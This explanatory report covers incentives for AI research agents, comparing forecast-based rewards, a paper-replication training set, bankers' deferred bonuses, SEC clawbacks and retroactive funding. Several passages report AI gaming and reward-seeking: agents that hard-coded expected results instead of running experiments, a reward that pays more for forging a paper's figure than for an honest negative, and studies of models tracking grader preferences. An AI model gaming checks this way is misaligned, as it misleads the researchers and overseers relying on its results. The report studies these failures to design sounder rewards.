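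Predictions of this quality can help researchers decide which claims to replicate. In the third round, 71% of the lowest-rated claims failed, compared with 54% of all claims. If this pattern held elsewhere, replicating the lowest-rated claims would find more failures than replicating claims chosen at random.

They are much less suitable as a reward. An agent in training would be trying to satisfy the software, unlike the researchers who wrote these claims. It could learn to report the effect sizes and p-values that the software scores highly. In the experiments with corrupted checkers, errors that a model can learn to trigger did far more damage than random ones.

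### Rewarding an honest forecast

The agent could instead state the chance that its own claim will survive, and receive a reward that depends on the forecast and the eventual outcome. This requires a proper scoring rule, under which the honest probability earns the most on average. The Brier score is one. If a claim has a true chance p of surviving and the agent states q, the expected penalty is

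p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

The average penalty is smallest when the stated probability q equals the true probability p. For a claim with a true probability of 60%, the average penalty is 0.24 for stating 60% and 0.36 for stating 95%.

The penalty alone would be a bad incentive, because the agent controls the claim as well as the forecast. It could take a claim with a 40% chance, spoil it deliberately, and predict its failure with certainty. Adding a reward of 1 for survival removes this temptation:

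reward = o − (q − o)².

Here o is 1 if the claim survives and 0 if it collapses. An honest agent's expected reward is now p − p(1 − p), or p². Making a claim sounder always raises this expected reward, and an honest forecast for a worthless claim earns nothing. We can apply the rule to the earlier example, in which the same budget allowed either careful work with 3 passing claims or quick work with 10.

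| Strategy and stated chance of survival | Surviving claims | Collapsed claims | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, states 95% | 2.85 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
| Quick, states 40% | 4 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Quick, states 95% | 4 | 6 | −1.4 |
| Quick, knows which claims will survive | 4 | 6 | 4.0 |

Taking back the reward for each claim that later collapsed still left the quick strategy ahead, 4 to 2.85. Under the forecasting rule, the careful strategy scores higher unless the quick agent can tell which of its claims will last. If it can, it deserves the higher reward, because it gives readers four lasting results and warns them about the other six.

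Trivial claims remain a problem because an agent can be almost certain of them and earn a reward of nearly 1 for each. A developer would have to multiply the reward by a measure of the claim's importance, and someone would have to judge that importance.

The rule also rewards the agent for predicting the recorded outcome, which may differ from the truth. Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of being true, reviewers find only one in ten false claims, and every other claim counts as a survivor. The claim then has a 94% chance of being recorded as a survivor, and the agent earns the most by forecasting 94%. Testing a random sample of claims and basing rewards only on that sample would solve this, provided the tests are accurate. The developer would need to replicate the sampled claims, which is practical only if replication takes few resources.

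### Training an agent to replicate papers

*Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) introduces Replica, a set of 310 training tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent receives a paper with one results figure removed and has 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end processor to recreate the figure. If the full experiment would take too long, the agent has to design a faithful smaller version.

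The agent, Faraday, is a model with 27 billion parameters that directs a much larger coding agent, Codex. To set the reward, one language model writes a rubric for each task and another uses it to grade the work on five criteria: how closely the figure matches the original, how well the replication supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted honestly. The score is the average of the five, and during training Falck and colleagues averaged three gradings of each attempt to reduce noise.

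Faraday scored higher than both Claude Opus 4.8 and Codex on 60% of the 68 tasks withheld from training. Its average score on the withheld tasks was 6% above Claude's and 8% above Codex's. In some of the tasks where the scores differed most, the other agents hard-coded the expected result, while Faraday ran the experiment. Rewriting Codex's instructions over 24 rounds barely reduced its gap with Faraday, so Faraday seems to have learned something in training that better instructions could not supply.

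The grades are only a rough guide to quality. Agreement between the grader's rankings and those of human experts was 0.19 on a scale from −1 (reversed order) to 1 (identical order), and agreement among the experts was 0.30. Falck and colleagues had chosen tasks on which two automated graders disagreed, so agreement may be better on ordinary tasks. In a separate comparison, experts reviewed 41 cases in which the grader had rated Faraday's work much better than that of both rival agents, and they preferred Faraday's work to both rivals' in 29.

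Replica also trains an agent to confirm results rather than to find out whether they are true. If a paper's claim is false, an honest replication will not match the figure or support the claim. An agent that scored zero on those two criteria and full marks on the other three would receive 0.6, while one that produced the expected figure anyway could receive more. The graders might catch a forged result, but the reward is still higher for agreeing with the paper. Training an agent to detect false claims would require papers that failed to replicate as well as sound ones, and a reward that is as high for a well-supported negative verdict as for a positive one.

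Such a set could also be used to measure the agent's error rates, which determine how reliable its verdicts are. Suppose an agent confirms 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones, and half of the claims are true. A claim it confirms then has a 73% chance of being true, and one it fails to confirm has a 22% chance, so its verdicts would be useful as an early warning but would not settle whether a claim is true.

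Within these limits, replication that needs little computing could allow some claims to be judged years sooner. An agent could rerun a machine-learning result with new random seeds and datasets on the day another agent produced it, exposing lucky runs and many coding errors. Replication would help less with large experiments. Falck and colleagues tried eight bigger tasks, each expected to need at most eight hours on eight processors, and Faraday beat Claude on five. They have not checked how well the grader works on tasks of that size.

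### Where checking is already the bottleneck

The supply of claims is growing faster than the capacity to check them. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* reports just under 4 million scientific publications in 2000 and over 10 million in 2024, and notes that the number of reviewers has not kept pace. Google DeepMind reports that agents have made ideas abundant and relatively easy to produce, while the gap between proposing ideas and validating them is widening in most disciplines, with mathematics and computer science as partial exceptions.

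Laboratory work is harder to speed up. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs to treat liver scarring. He chose two candidates, and Co-Scientist suggested three. In tests on living human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs blocked the scarring, and neither of Peltz's helped. Only the laboratory tests could show that Co-Scientist's suggestions were better. Robots can automate some laboratory work, but only in some fields, and cells still take time to grow.

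Easy analysis can make the backlog worse. In an experiment in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, two agents received the same American health survey and opposite instructions. One found that people with more vitamin D in their blood had slightly fewer symptoms of depression, with a p-value of 0.0006. The other found no relationship. Both used defensible methods. The paper recommends having agents try to refute every claim before publication, since they can now do this as easily as they can run the original analysis. This would expose results that depend on one choice of method, but it would not settle whether vitamin D affects depression.

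Cheaper replication increases the share of claims that are replicated only if the cost of replicating claims falls faster than the cost of producing them. Suppose a field produces 1,000 claims a year and can afford to replicate 50, or 5%. If agents increase the number of claims fivefold and cut the cost of replication to a fifth, the share stays at 5%. That may be realistic for research done entirely on computers. In a field that depends on cell cultures, claims could increase fivefold while the number of replications stayed at 50, and the share would fall to 1%.

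Forecasts can be rewarded using a small random sample of claims, because every claim has the same chance of being tested. But if only 1% of claims are tested, an agent must produce 100 claims, on average, for each one that affects its training. Expert judgement can also be expensive, even for computational work. For Replica, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings at £150 each, a total of £17,550 before bonuses, just to check the grader.

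## Institutions that pay late: deferred pay, clawbacks and retroactive funding

People have a long record of working for late rewards, which AI research agents lack. Banks hold back part of their staff's bonuses for years, American companies have to recover executives' bonuses after accounting errors, and some funders and prize committees pay only for work that has already proved valuable.

These arrangements resemble two possible remedies for rewards that come too early. Under escrowed credit, a researcher earns a reward at the first check but loses it if the claim fails within a set period. Under retroactive reward, a funder decides and pays the reward only after later evidence comes in. A clawback, which takes back money already paid, works like escrow except that the recipient holds the money in the meantime.

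### How long to hold back pay

Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021), in *Only Time Will Tell*, asked when an employer should pay someone whose work can be judged only gradually. Waiting gives the employer more evidence about what the person did, but it also costs more, because most people want a larger payment to make up for the delay.

The theory measures the evidence available at time t by its informativeness,

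I(t) = 1 − P(best record | careless work) / P(best record | careful work).

The best record is the one that gives the strongest evidence of careful work. For a published claim, that would usually be a record showing that the claim still stands. Informativeness can't fall over time, because the employer can always ignore new evidence.

Suppose careful claims never collapse and 60% of careless ones eventually do, following the simple retraction curve with its two-year median. The share of careless claims that have collapsed after t years is then I(t) = 0.6 × (1 − 2^(−t/2)). A funder offers a reward worth B to the researcher today, payable after t years if the claim still stands. Careful work earns B and careless work earns B × (1 − I(t)) on average, so taking care gains the researcher B × I(t). If care costs the researcher an extra $1,000, B must be at least $1,000 / I(t) to cover it.

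The researcher also discounts future money by 10 percentage points a year more than the funder does. A reward paid after t years that is worth B to the researcher today therefore costs the funder B × e^(0.1t) in today's money.

| Payment after | Informativeness | Value to the researcher | Cost to the funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.18 | $5,690 | $6,290 |
| 2 years | 0.30 | $3,330 | $4,070 |
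| 4 years | 0.45 | $2,220 | $3,320 |
| 10 years | 0.58 | $1,720 | $4,680 |

After one year the evidence is so weak that only a very large reward makes care worthwhile. After ten years it is much better, but the researcher's impatience has nearly tripled the cost of each dollar of value. The lowest cost comes at about 4.3 years. In general, the funder should wait until the growth rate of informativeness has fallen to the difference between the two discount rates, Δr:

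I′(t) / I(t) = Δr.

If the difference were 20 percentage points instead of 10, the best delay would be 2.9 years, and if it were 5 points, about six years. The best delay depends on the researcher as well as the field, because someone with rent to pay and a two-year contract is likely to be far less patient than a tenured professor.

This rule applies when the reward needed to encourage care is already enough to attract the person. Someone with better offers elsewhere has to be paid more, and the employer can then pay sooner. It may be best to split the payment into an early part that attracts the person and a late part that rewards care. For people who dislike risk, the best contract spreads payments over more dates and outcomes, and requires better performance for the same payment as time passes. The 2019 discussion-paper version of *Only Time Will Tell* notes that companies with more research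 and development defer executives' pay for longer, as the theory predicts if evidence about such work arrives late.

The model has one worker who makes one choice, and an employer who can be trusted to pay. It also rules out fines, so the worker can lose only the reward. An earlier paper, *Regulating Deferred Incentive Pay* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2014), gave the worker two tasks: winning business, which the employer sees at once, and diligence, which the employer learns about only gradually. A researcher whose results must pass a check and also be sound is in much the same position. If a regulator imposes a longer delay in pay than the employer would have chosen, rewarding diligence becomes more expensive, and the employer may reward it less.

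### Bankers' bonuses in the United Kingdom

A bank loan or trade can look profitable for years before it fails, so a bonus paid at the end of the first year rewards profits that may not last. British regulators therefore make banks defer part of the bonuses of "material risk takers", staff whose decisions could seriously harm the bank. The current rules date from October 2025 and appear in *PS21/25* (2025), published by the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks.

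Banks have to defer 40% of a bonus up to £660,000 and 60% of anything above that, for at least four years. Some lower-paid and short-term staff are exempt. Senior managers used to face a longer deferral of up to seven years, and then had to keep any shares they received for another six to 12 months, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*.

The regulators first proposed five years for senior managers. They settled on four after banks asked for shorter periods, partly to bring Britain closer to other countries and help its banks recruit. The PRA also considered its own recent cases, in which about 70% of bad outcomes came to light within four years of the decision that caused them, but fewer than half did so within three. Waiting the extra year reveals many more bad outcomes, so the theory supports the PRA's rejection of three years. The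 figures don't show that four years is better than five, because the PRA did not say how many more cases appeared in the fifth year.

A four-year deferral is also weaker than it sounds, because the bank can pay out the deferred money in instalments. The bank defers £468,000 of a £1 million bonus. If it pays this in four equal yearly parts, it holds only £117,000, or 12% of the bonus, after three years. More than half of the bad outcomes took longer than that to appear. The bank will usually hold little of the original bonus when it learns of a problem, and in about 30% of cases it will hold none.

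The bank can make up for this by cutting the banker's other bonuses. The rules let it reduce any deferred pay it hasn't yet paid out, even from years unconnected with the problem, and the PRA expects it to stop payments during an investigation. A banker with the same bonus every year would have up to £1.17 million deferred at once, which is more than a full year's bonus. That is a strong incentive for someone who expects to stay, but a weaker one for a new recruit with little deferred pay.

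The PRA's figures show when problems came to light, but not whether deferral prevented any. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar bankers under different deferral rules.

### The American clawback rule

Under the American rule, companies recover bonuses they have already paid. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, issued *Listing Standards for Recovery of Erroneously Awarded Compensation* in 2022. The rule required nearly every company listed on a US exchange to adopt a policy for recovering bonuses from its executive officers. If a company has to correct its accounts, it must recover any bonus from the previous three financial years that the executives would not have received under the correct figures.

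For example, an executive who received $1 million but would have received $700,000 under the correct accounts has to return $300,000, whether or not the executive caused the error or knew about it. An older law required proof of misconduct and covered only the chief executive and the finance chief. The SEC reasoned that executives should not keep money they would not have earned under correct accounts, and it left company boards little discretion.

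The rule also covers smaller corrections, known as "little r" restatements, which fix past errors that were minor at the time but would distort the current accounts if left alone. Hester Peirce, an SEC commissioner, objected that the law did not require this and that companies would have to analyse errors that had never affected anyone's pay (Peirce, 2022). But excluding these corrections would have given executives a reason to describe serious errors as small ones.

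Recoveries are rare so far. According to *Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026), 142 companies reported correcting an error in the first half of 2026. Of these, 57 said they had checked whether they needed to recover any pay, four disclosed recovering some, and four others had not finished their analysis. In one case from 2025, the department-store company Macy's recovered $600,000 after misclassifying more than $150 million of delivery costs over three years.

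A clawback rule can change companies' behaviour without leading to many recoveries of pay. The University of Colorado Boulder's *After new SEC rule, companies are strengthening accounting—not executive pay* (2025) describes a working paper that used data from 2019 to 2024 to compare companies that first adopted a clawback policy because of the rule with companies that already had one. The newly affected companies hired more accountants, paid more for audits and published their earnings sooner. The researchers did not find that boards raised executives' pay to compensate for the new risk or based less of it on performance, both of which critics had expected. The University at Buffalo's *Federal regulation makes companies more honest* (2025) reports that some companies tied more of their chief executive's pay to performance.

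Investors seem to have approved of the rule, as the share prices of affected companies rose by about 1% to 2% around the main SEC announcements. The Weinberg Center's *More Exciting Scholarship from Professor Mahmud* reports that companies without a clawback policy also gained an average of $38.6 million in value when the SEC first proposed the rule in 2015.

More accountants and larger audit fees are signs of effort, but fewer errors would be better evidence that the clawback rule works. Accounting errors often take years to surface, which delays both clawbacks and studies of whether the rule reduces errors.

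### Manipulation that the rule does not cover

Hundreds of companies adopted clawbacks before they became compulsory. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, studied how their managers responded. A manager who wants to report higher profits can adjust the accounts, for instance by assuming that fewer customers will fail to pay. Auditors may later reject this and force a correction, which triggers the clawback. A manager can also cut spending on research or advertising, which raises this year's profit but lowers later profits. This doesn't trigger the clawback, because the accounts are still accurate.

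Chan and colleagues matched 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that had not, and compared how each group changed over time. After adoption, managers inflated profits less through accounting and more through spending cuts and similar measures. This shift occurred in 58% of the adopters and 30% of the others. Total manipulation did not fall, and may have risen slightly (p = 0.064). Adopters that relied more on spending cuts and similar measures had higher profits and share returns at first, but the advantage disappeared after three years.

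The companies chose whether to adopt a clawback, so an unmeasured difference between adopters and non-adopters could have contributed to the shift. Chan and colleagues calculated that the difference would have to be large to explain the result. The shift was also concentrated in fast-growing companies and those whose shareholders trade often, where managers face the most pressure to meet short-term targets.

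An experiment suggests that close supervision can prevent the shift. In the American Accounting Association's *How Board Monitoring and Mandated Clawbacks Shape Managers' Use of Discretion*, 127 experienced business students played chief executives. A compulsory clawback led them to cut items such as advertising instead of adjusting the accounts when the company's board was weak, but not when it was strong. The details of the policy may matter too. Erkens, Gan and Yurtoglu, in *Not all clawbacks are the same*, found better financial reporting after companies adopted strong clawback provisions, though such companies may also be improving their management in other ways.

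Escrowed credit for research could have a similar side effect. If researchers lost credit only when a journal retracted their paper, they would have good reason to avoid impossible numbers and fabricated data, but much less reason to avoid vague wording or choosing the most flattering of many runs. Journals seldom retract papers for either of the latter faults. Replicating a random sample of claims would cover more kinds of fault.

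Clawbacks may also make people resist corrections. Pyzoha (2013), in *The Effects of Executive Compensation and Auditor Industry Specialization*, asked 60 finance executives about a case in which the auditor had proposed a correction that would trigger a clawback. They were less willing to accept the correction when incentives made up more of the executive's pay. A specialist auditor reduced this resistance. Every participant faced a clawback, so the experiment shows the effect of having more to lose but doesn't test whether people resist corrections more with a clawback than without one.

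Science depends heavily on authors to admit mistakes and share their data. An escrow scheme that penalized all failed claims equally would discourage both. A lower penalty for authors who report their own errors would help, especially if they do so before anyone else notices.

### Deposits and paid error-finding

Another way to make people answer for a claim is to require a deposit when they make it. Anyone can then challenge the claim within a set period, and a challenger who succeeds receives some or all of the deposit. Some blockchain services, such as UMA's "optimistic oracle", settle factual questions this way. They accept an answer unless somebody disputes it, and challengers must also put up money, which discourages frivolous disputes.

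A deposit pays for checking only when enough claims are false. Suppose that examining a claim costs $500 and a successful challenger receives a deposit of $5,000. If 20% of claims are false and a careful examination always detects them, a challenger receives $1,000 per claim on average and spends $500. Once fewer than 10% are false, checking loses money and challengers stop. A larger deposit would lower this threshold, but it would also exclude researchers who could not afford it. The challenge period also has to leave enough time for checking. A few hours may be enough for a sports result, but a replication can take a year.

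The ERROR project, which the psychologist Malte Elson and colleagues launched at the University of Bern in 2024, avoids the first of these problems by paying specialists to look for mistakes in influential published papers. A reviewer receives a fee of up to 1,000 Swiss francs whatever the outcome, and a bonus of up to 2,500 francs that depends on how serious the errors are. The fee makes checking worthwhile even when most papers are sound.

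The authors have to agree to take part, and they receive a small payment, with more if the reviewer finds no serious errors. Their cooperation gives reviewers data and code they might not otherwise see. But authors who suspect a problem in their own work can decline, so the error rate among the papers examined may be lower than in the literature as a whole. A funder could remove this bias by making consent to a later audit a condition of every grant.

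Paying reviewers to find errors complements escrow, because an escrow scheme can withhold pay only when somebody discovers that a claim has failed. But an independent judge needs to rate the errors, since reviewers earn more by describing a minor mistake as a major one.

### How large the forfeit has to be

In the earlier budget example, the careful strategy earned more than the quick one only if the penalty for each collapse was more than about 1.2 times the reward for a claim. A five-year escrow catches 82% of collapses, so the penalty for each collapse it catches has to be about 1.46 times the reward (1.2 / 0.82).

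Ordinary escrow cannot impose such a penalty, because the most an agent can lose on a claim is the reward for it. With a penalty of that size, the quick strategy still earns 10 − 0.82 × 6, or about 5.1, against 2.9 for the careful one. Clawbacks have the same limit. The American rule recovers only the excess part of a bonus, so an executive who inflates profits and has some chance of escaping detection still gains on average, counting only the bonus. The rest of the deterrent has to come from other laws against fraud.

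To reach 1.46, a scheme could require a deposit of 46% of the reward with every claim. It would be less expensive for the researcher if the scheme took the extra amount from other credit in escrow, as British banks can do with bonuses from other years. An agent using the quick strategy would then forfeit about 7.2 of its 10 rewards and keep 2.8, the same as an agent using the careful strategy. Taking credit from escrow works only if the agent has enough of it, and an agent that had made a single claim would have no other credit to forfeit.

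The 82% is also optimistic, because it covers only claims that journals eventually retract. If journals eventually retracted only one in five false claims, the escrow would catch 16% of them, and the penalty would have to be about 7.3 times the reward. At that level, it would make more sense to spend money on finding errors than to raise the penalty.

A high penalty is hard to justify as fair. The American rule takes back a bonus regardless of who was at fault, which is easier to defend because executives lose only money they would not have received had the accounts been accurate. A penalty of 1.46 times the reward leaves the researcher worse off than if the claim had never passed. Limiting the part above the reward to cases of misconduct would seem fairer, but it would not deter the quick strategy in the example, which produces many claims with little checking but involves no dishonesty.

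### Certificates of impact

Retroactive reward avoids penalties, but it leaves researchers without money while they work. Certificates of impact are one proposed solution. Someone who completes a useful project issues a certificate that represents the credit for it, and can sell the certificate to a funder or an investor, who can keep or resell it. If investors know that funders buy certificates for projects that turn out well, they will buy promising ones early, and the people who do the work can be paid before the evidence arrives.

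This moves the risk to the investor, who expects to be paid for taking it. Suppose a researcher needs $10,000 and the work has a 20% chance of proving valuable after five years. An investor who wants an average return of 10% a year needs to get back an average of about $16,100 per project, so the later funder has to pay about $80,500 for each success. Most of that covers the four projects in five that fail.

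Paul Christiano and Katja Grace tried the idea in 2015. They invited people to submit work they had already done, such as essays and events, and set aside about $1,000 a month to buy all or part of the certificates. They were testing whether people could agree on prices for past work. The sums were too small and the trial was too short to show whether the hope of selling a certificate changes what people choose to work on.

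Certificates also have a weakness when projects can do harm, because an investor can lose no more than the purchase price, however bad the result. A project with an equal chance of a large benefit and an even larger harm could therefore attract investors, even though its expected effect is harmful. Similarly, a market in certificates for research claims would not account for the damage that false results do to later work, and would still favour the quick strategy in the budget example. The funder could correct this by refusing to buy any certificate from a team whose other claims had proved false, which amounts to adding a penalty.

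### Optimism's funding rounds

Optimism, a network that processes transactions for the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has run the largest trial of retroactive funding. Its founders argued that it is easier to agree on what has been useful than to predict what will be. Optimism therefore set aside money for software, teaching and other work that had already benefited the network, and let a panel of voters called badgeholders decide who received it.

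| Round | Total paid | Projects paid | How the judges decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2021) | $1 million | 58 | About two dozen judges voted on projects |
| 2 (2023) | 10 million OP tokens | 195 | About 70 judges voted on projects |
| 3 (2023–24) | 30 million OP tokens | 501 | More than 100 judges voted on projects |
| 4 (2024) | 10 million OP tokens | 207 | Judges voted on measures of impact, which then determined the payments |

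The third round was worth roughly $100 million at the time and attracted more than 600 applications, more than any volunteer could examine. A project also needed votes from at least 17 judges to receive anything, so well-known projects had an advantage and applicants had a reason to campaign. Optimism then split the programme into narrower rounds. In the fourth, judges chose how much weight to give to measures such as the number of users and the fees a project generated, instead of rating projects one by one.

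The change reduced the judges' workload, but it gave developers a reason to raise those numbers. Goodhart's law still applies when the measurement comes later. For example, a project can attract more transactions by rewarding people for making them, even if the transactions serve no purpose.

Optimism's experience is therefore better evidence about the difficulty of judging than about the effects of waiting. Optimism showed that a funder can distribute large sums for past work and that many people will apply. But the same projects might have gone ahead without the prospect of payment, so we don't know whether it led anyone to do more durable work. Most of the work was also fairly recent, and the judges assessed whether it had been useful, which is different from whether a scientific claim is true.

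### Prizes that arrive decades later

The Nobel committees usually wait until a discovery is well established before awarding a prize, and the wait has grown. In 2014 the physicist Santo Fortunato and colleagues reported that the share of physics prizes awarded more than 20 years after the discovery had risen from 11% before 1940 to 60% since 1985. Over the same periods, the share rose from 15% to 52% in chemistry and from 24% to 45% in physiology or medicine.

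Some scientists die before the Nobel committee is ready to reward their work. In 1964 Peter Higgs and, separately, François Englert and Robert Brout proposed the mechanism that gives some fundamental particles their mass. Experimenters found the predicted particle in 2012, and Higgs and Englert shared the Nobel Prize in 2013. Brout had died in 2011, and the rules do not allow posthumous nominations.

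A reward this late can do little to pay for the work. To someone who discounts future money at 10% a year, a prize certain to arrive in 25 years is worth about 9% of its face value today. Universities and public funders pay scientists' salaries, and scientists without such support cannot afford to wait. The prize may still influence what ambitious scientists work on, because they can hope for recognition long before the money arrives.

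Test-of-time awards have a shorter and more regular delay. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS, for example, honours papers from about ten years earlier, which is long enough to see which ideas other researchers took up. But the winners are usually famous by then, so the award mostly confirms credit they have already received.

Waiting doesn't guarantee a correct verdict either. In 1913, Johannes Fibiger reported that a parasitic worm caused stomach cancer in rats, and he received the 1926 Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine for the finding. Later researchers concluded that the worm did not cause cancer and that a lack of vitamin A probably explained much of what he had seen.

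### Escrow and retroactive reward compared

Retroactive reward and escrow without an extra penalty would pay for the same claims if later reviewers examined every claim. In practice, the two differ in several ways.

| | Escrowed credit | Retroactive reward |
|---|---|---|
| Who carries the risk while waiting | The researcher, who may lose a reward already granted | The researcher, or an investor who buys a certificate |
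| A claim that nobody re-examines | Keeps its reward | Earns nothing |
| A claim that collapses | Loses its reward, and possibly more | Earns nothing |
| A sound idea that fails the first check | Earns nothing | Can still earn a reward |
| What the later judge decides | Whether a claim has collapsed | Which claims succeeded, and how much they were worth |

How a scheme treats unexamined claims matters most when few claims are checked. If reviewers examine only one claim in ten, the quick strategy earns 10 − 0.6, or 9.4, under escrow with no extra penalty, and the careful one earns about 3. The quick strategy's advantage is almost as large as with a reward at the first check. If a retroactive funder pays only for claims that reviewers have confirmed, the quick strategy earns 0.4 and the careful one 0.285, so the quick strategy earns about 1.4 times as much, compared with about three times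 as much under escrow. The funder can make up for the lower payments by multiplying each by ten, but researchers' pay would then depend heavily on which claims reviewers happened to choose.

Both schemes discourage bold claims, and escrow does so more strongly. Suppose a safe claim has a 95% chance of surviving, a bold one has a 40% chance, and both pass the first check. With an escrow that catches 82% of collapses and a penalty of 1.46 times the reward, the safe claim earns an average of 0.94 times the reward and the bold one 0.28. To make researchers equally willing to make either claim, a funder would have to multiply both the reward and the penalty for the bold one by about 3.3. If every surviving claim receives a retroactive reward instead, the averages are 0.95 and 0.40, and the funder would only have to multiply the bold claim's reward by about 2.4.

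Neither scheme distinguishes a careful test of an unlikely idea from careless work that failed. Researchers could state in advance how likely they think a claim is to survive, as in the forecasting rule in the previous section, and forfeit less when a claim they labelled doubtful fails.

The later judge has a harder job under retroactive reward than under escrow. Under escrow, the judge has to decide whether a particular claim has failed, and a replication or an error in the data is often enough to settle that. A retroactive funder also has to compare very different kinds of success and decide how much each is worth. Optimism's judges struggled to do this for hundreds of projects, even though they could see how many people used each one.

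The judge may also have a financial interest in the verdict. A funder that keeps forfeited credit saves money whenever it declares that a claim has collapsed, and one that has promised retroactive rewards saves money by recognising fewer successes. Optimism avoided the second problem by fixing the total for each round in advance, so giving less to one project left more for the others. An escrow scheme could avoid the first by giving forfeited credit to a separate fund for replications.

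## Whether a late reward can influence an AI agent

Deferred pay can influence bankers and executives because they expect to be around, and to want the money, when it arrives. Neither is clearly true of an AI model, because developers replace models within months and nobody has established that a model wants anything a funder could give it. A late verdict can still affect AI research if a developer uses it to train a later model, or promises a model already at work a future reward that depends on it.

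### Models change faster than verdicts arrive

Anthropic's agent experiments used Claude Opus 4.6 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in August. If a developer releases a version every four months, a paper retracted after 21 months, the median time to retraction, will come from a model about five versions old. The developer may have kept that model's weights, but training them further would improve a model that nobody uses.

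The old transcripts are more useful because they record the agent's prompt, reasoning, actions and report. A developer can attach a late verdict to each transcript and train a successor on it. Training can continue in the meantime, because the developer can give a provisional reward at the time and revise the record later.

The difficulty is that GRPO and similar algorithms are meant to learn from the model's own recent attempts. When the attempts come from an older policy (the technical term for how a model chooses its outputs), the algorithm corrects for the difference with the ratio

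w = probability under the current model / probability under the model that wrote the text.

If the old model had a 20% chance of writing a step and its successor has a 2% chance, the ratio w is 0.1, and a reward for that step has a tenth of its normal effect. Small differences multiply across tokens (words or parts of words). If the successor gives each of 1,000 tokens 99% of its old probability, the ratio for the whole text is about 0.00004. GRPO avoids such extreme values by treating tokens separately and limiting the ratio's effect, so its correction is only approximate.

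Even short delays can harm training. *Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) compared three algorithms that made 4, 8 or 16 updates from each batch of attempts, and all three had lower average accuracy at 16 updates than at 4. *BAPO* (2025) reports that older data made training unstable and sometimes caused it to break down. But *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) found useful information in attempts even at a staleness setting of 1,024. It traces the instability to certain negative updates, which make a poorly scored output less likely. However, the late verdicts of most interest here are findings that a claim has collapsed, and those would produce negative updates.

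These experiments reused attempts from a slightly earlier state of the same model. A successor may differ in size, training data and even how it splits text into tokens, so the mismatch would probably be much larger. The successor would also learn little from penalties for bugs it no longer writes, and the old transcripts would contain none of its new mistakes.

### Tracing a verdict to the action behind it

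Credit assignment means deciding which earlier action led to a later reward. Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to produce a paper, and a journal later retracts it because test data leaked into training at step 12. GRPO gives every step in an attempt the same advantage, so it would penalize the 39 sound steps as much as the leak.

Long tasks also make the reward noisier, because a later mistake can spoil the result of a good step (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From Outcomes to Actions*). If an agent gets each later step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the task, a good step leads to success 77% of the time when five steps remain, but 8% of the time when 50 remain.

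Jiang and colleagues' method, Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO), compares an agent's actions with those in successful attempts. A separate model represents each action by its meaning, so two differently worded searches for the same fact count as nearly the same action. An action in a failed attempt can still earn credit if it resembles those in successful attempts. With a 7-billion-parameter model, HPO averaged about 44% on seven sets of search questions, compared with 39.5% for GRPO.

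*RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses the agent's own model to assign credit. After a task ends, the model scores how likely each action was, first from the information available to the agent at the time and then with the final outcome added to the prompt. The method divides the second score by the first, then divides that ratio by the attempt's average ratio to get the weight for the action's reward. If adding the outcome doubles an action's score and the average ratio is 1.25, the weight is 1.6. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that this measures relevance, not cause. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way completed 96% of simulated household tasks and 79% of simulated shopping tasks.

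Both papers call their tasks "long-horizon", which in machine learning usually refers to the number of decisions within one task. The household tasks in *RELACE* end after at most 50 steps and the shopping tasks after 15, and the reward arrives as soon as the task ends. Success on these benchmarks is therefore little evidence about whether rewards that arrive years later can influence an agent.

Some of the ideas may still apply. A retraction notice often describes the fault, so a model that reads it beside the transcript might find the leak at step 12. RELACE could work poorly in its current form because it multiplies each step's weight by the final reward. If a claim that later fails scores zero, every step in that attempt also gets zero. The method would then have to compare attempts that passed through the same situation, and such attempts are common in a simulated kitchen but rare in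 research.

HPO offers some evidence that old successes stay useful. One version compared actions with a stored set of successes that the model had produced before training. This version scored 39.2% with a 3-billion-parameter model, against 37.5% for a version that used fresh successes, and the two were almost equal with the larger model. When Jiang and colleagues removed the final reward in another run and trained only on the comparison with stored successes, the model was only marginally worse. A developer could reward a new agent for working in ways that previously led to lasting claims. However, the search questions have known answers, and a method that suited an old research problem may not suit a new one.

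### Promising a reward to a deployed agent

Training on late verdicts works even if the agent expects no reward. But a developer's promise to reward the agent in two years if its claim still stands can improve the claim only if the agent values the reward, expects the developer to keep the promise, and works differently because of it.

It is also unclear who would receive the reward. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* asks whether a deal with one chat session would bind the underlying model or any of its other sessions. After two years, the session will be over and the developer will probably have replaced the model. The reward could instead go to a recipient likely to still exist, such as a charity.

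Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Kyle Fish of Anthropic tried a payment of this kind. They let Claude 3 Opus object to tasks instead of misleading the researchers, and in some cases offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes of its choice in return. Claude accepted the deal more than 75% of the time, and they donated the money. But Transformer reports that the money changed its behaviour no more than an offer to take its objection to Fish. The experiment is therefore evidence that a model can respond to an offer, but not that payment adds to the effect. It did not test whether a model would do more careful research for a later reward.

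There is stronger evidence that models respond to beliefs about how someone will grade them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of Python code and another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. If the first copy used that style in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap in the grader's favour would be 50 percentage points.

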